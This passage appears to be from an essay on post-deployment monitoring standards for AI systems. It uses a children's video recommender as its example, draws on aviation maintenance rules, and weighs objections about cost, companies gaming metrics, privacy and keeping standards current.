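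*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* gives better guidance on what to do after an alarm, and describes monitoring as useless without a plan for responding. It compares incremental updates, which are quick but can make a model forget what it learned earlier, with full retraining, which takes more resources but avoids biases that build up over many small updates. It also advises engineers to trace what changed, so they can return to an earlier version, filter certain inputs or take the system offline. It is teaching material, so it is not binding, and it sets no thresholds.

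In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to collect information that no single company has. They focus on language models but think most of their advice applies to other systems. Governments would link incident reports to data on how people use AI, request specific figures from companies, pay people to analyse them, and support tools such as watermarks that make AI outputs easier to trace. In the case of the video service, a regulator could notice that the same violent format had appeared on four services in a week and warn the rest.

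Stein and colleagues also list the drawbacks of each kind of data. Companies may look better in misuse figures if they detect less misuse, and the figures may help attackers. Industry-funded monitoring may be poor, while independent monitors need money and access. The paper's evidence comes from other industries. In health care, incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. This is a reason to require the second report in the maintenance file.

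### How aviation maintains aircraft

Aviation has rules for keeping aircraft safe after approval. EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)*, the European Union's rules on continuing airworthiness, makes an aircraft's owner (or, for airlines, the operator) responsible for ensuring that it flies only when airworthy. The CAA's *M.A.301 Continuing airworthiness tasks*, the British version of one of these rules, lists nine tasks, including pre-flight inspections, defect repairs and, for airlines and complex aircraft, a check on whether the maintenance programme is working.

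Several aviation rules have close counterparts in the maintenance file. Every aircraft needs a maintenance programme, approved by an authority, that specifies each task and how often to do it. Guidance calls for reviewing the programme at least once a year. Anyone responsible for an aircraft must tell both the authority and the organisation responsible for the design within 72 hours about any condition that endangers flight safety, and must later report how they will prevent a repeat. Corrections to the maintenance records must leave the original entry visible. Some records must be kept for at least a year after the aircraft permanently leaves service.

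To handle frequent changes, the rules also let an approved organisation amend the programme under a procedure that the authority has accepted in advance, much like a change plan for a medical device. But the organisation can't use this procedure to lengthen the interval between safety-related tasks. An AI standard could copy this approach. The video company could then add a monitor on its own authority but would need outside approval to halve its daily sample.

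Aviation also has airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct a known safety problem in every affected aircraft. Recommenders have no equivalent, but if several video services bought the same classifier and one found a format that defeated it, a similar order could require all of them to test for that format.

Aviation maintenance is a good model for assigning duties and keeping records, but a poor one for deciding what to measure. Mechanics can restore a worn part to an approved design, but retraining a video filter produces a new model, and no approved design specifies which videos it should block. Uploaders also look for whatever the filter misses, a problem that has no equivalent in the wear of aircraft parts. Airlines have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes, which everyone will notice. A platform may have less reason to block a video that frightens a child, since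 the child may tell nobody and the video may have made money.

### Objections to a standard

A standard can require the same entries in every file and let operators or sector regulators fill in the numbers, much as the 2011 bank guidance let each bank set its own limits. This would address the most obvious objection, that no threshold suits every system. Rao and colleagues report, for example, that some systems are worth having even if they work only for some inputs.

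Cost is a stronger objection, because the sample a service needs hardly depends on how many users it has. The $91,000 of reviewing in the file comes to 91 cents a year per child for a service with 100,000 children, but about $46 for one with 2,000. A small service could choose a cheaper design, such as recommending only 3,000 hand-checked videos. One full check would take 100 hours and cost $2,500, and the service would no longer need the daily sample, but children would have less choice and might get bored. Services that buy the same classifier could also share the cost of testing it, although each would still have to check its own recommendations.

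Aviation makes a similar allowance. EASA lets private owners of simpler aircraft manage the maintenance themselves, whereas an airline needs an approved organisation to do it. The private owner still may not fly an aircraft that isn't airworthy. A standard could likewise require less paperwork from a small video service while holding it to the same limit on the violence it shows children.

Companies may also game the metrics. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The video company might pressure its reviewers to pass doubtful videos. If 1 per cent of recommendations are unsuitable but reviewers pass half of those, the company will report 0.5 per cent. An auditor who spends about 33 hours watching 1,000 of the passed videos can expect to find about five unsuitable ones,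 and has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none. The auditor can also keep part of the must-block set secret so that engineers can't fit the classifier to it. These checks make cheating harder, but they don't help if the baseline omits an important harm.

A viewing history can reveal a lot about a child, but daily monitoring doesn't require recording who watched a video. It requires only a random sample of recommendations, with the video, the date, the language and the version of the system. The record should omit exact times, since Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can identify people even without names. Measuring harms that build up in one child over months does require that child's history. Researchers could ask families to donate it, but families who agree may differ from those who refuse, so a standard that protects privacy will be worse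 at detecting slow harms.

A standard may be out of date soon after publication. Lists of tests and attacks become outdated fastest, so they belong in a separate document that experts can revise every few months. Some harms from AI agents may not have a valid measure yet. In those cases, the file should record that the measure is missing and restrict what the agent may do.
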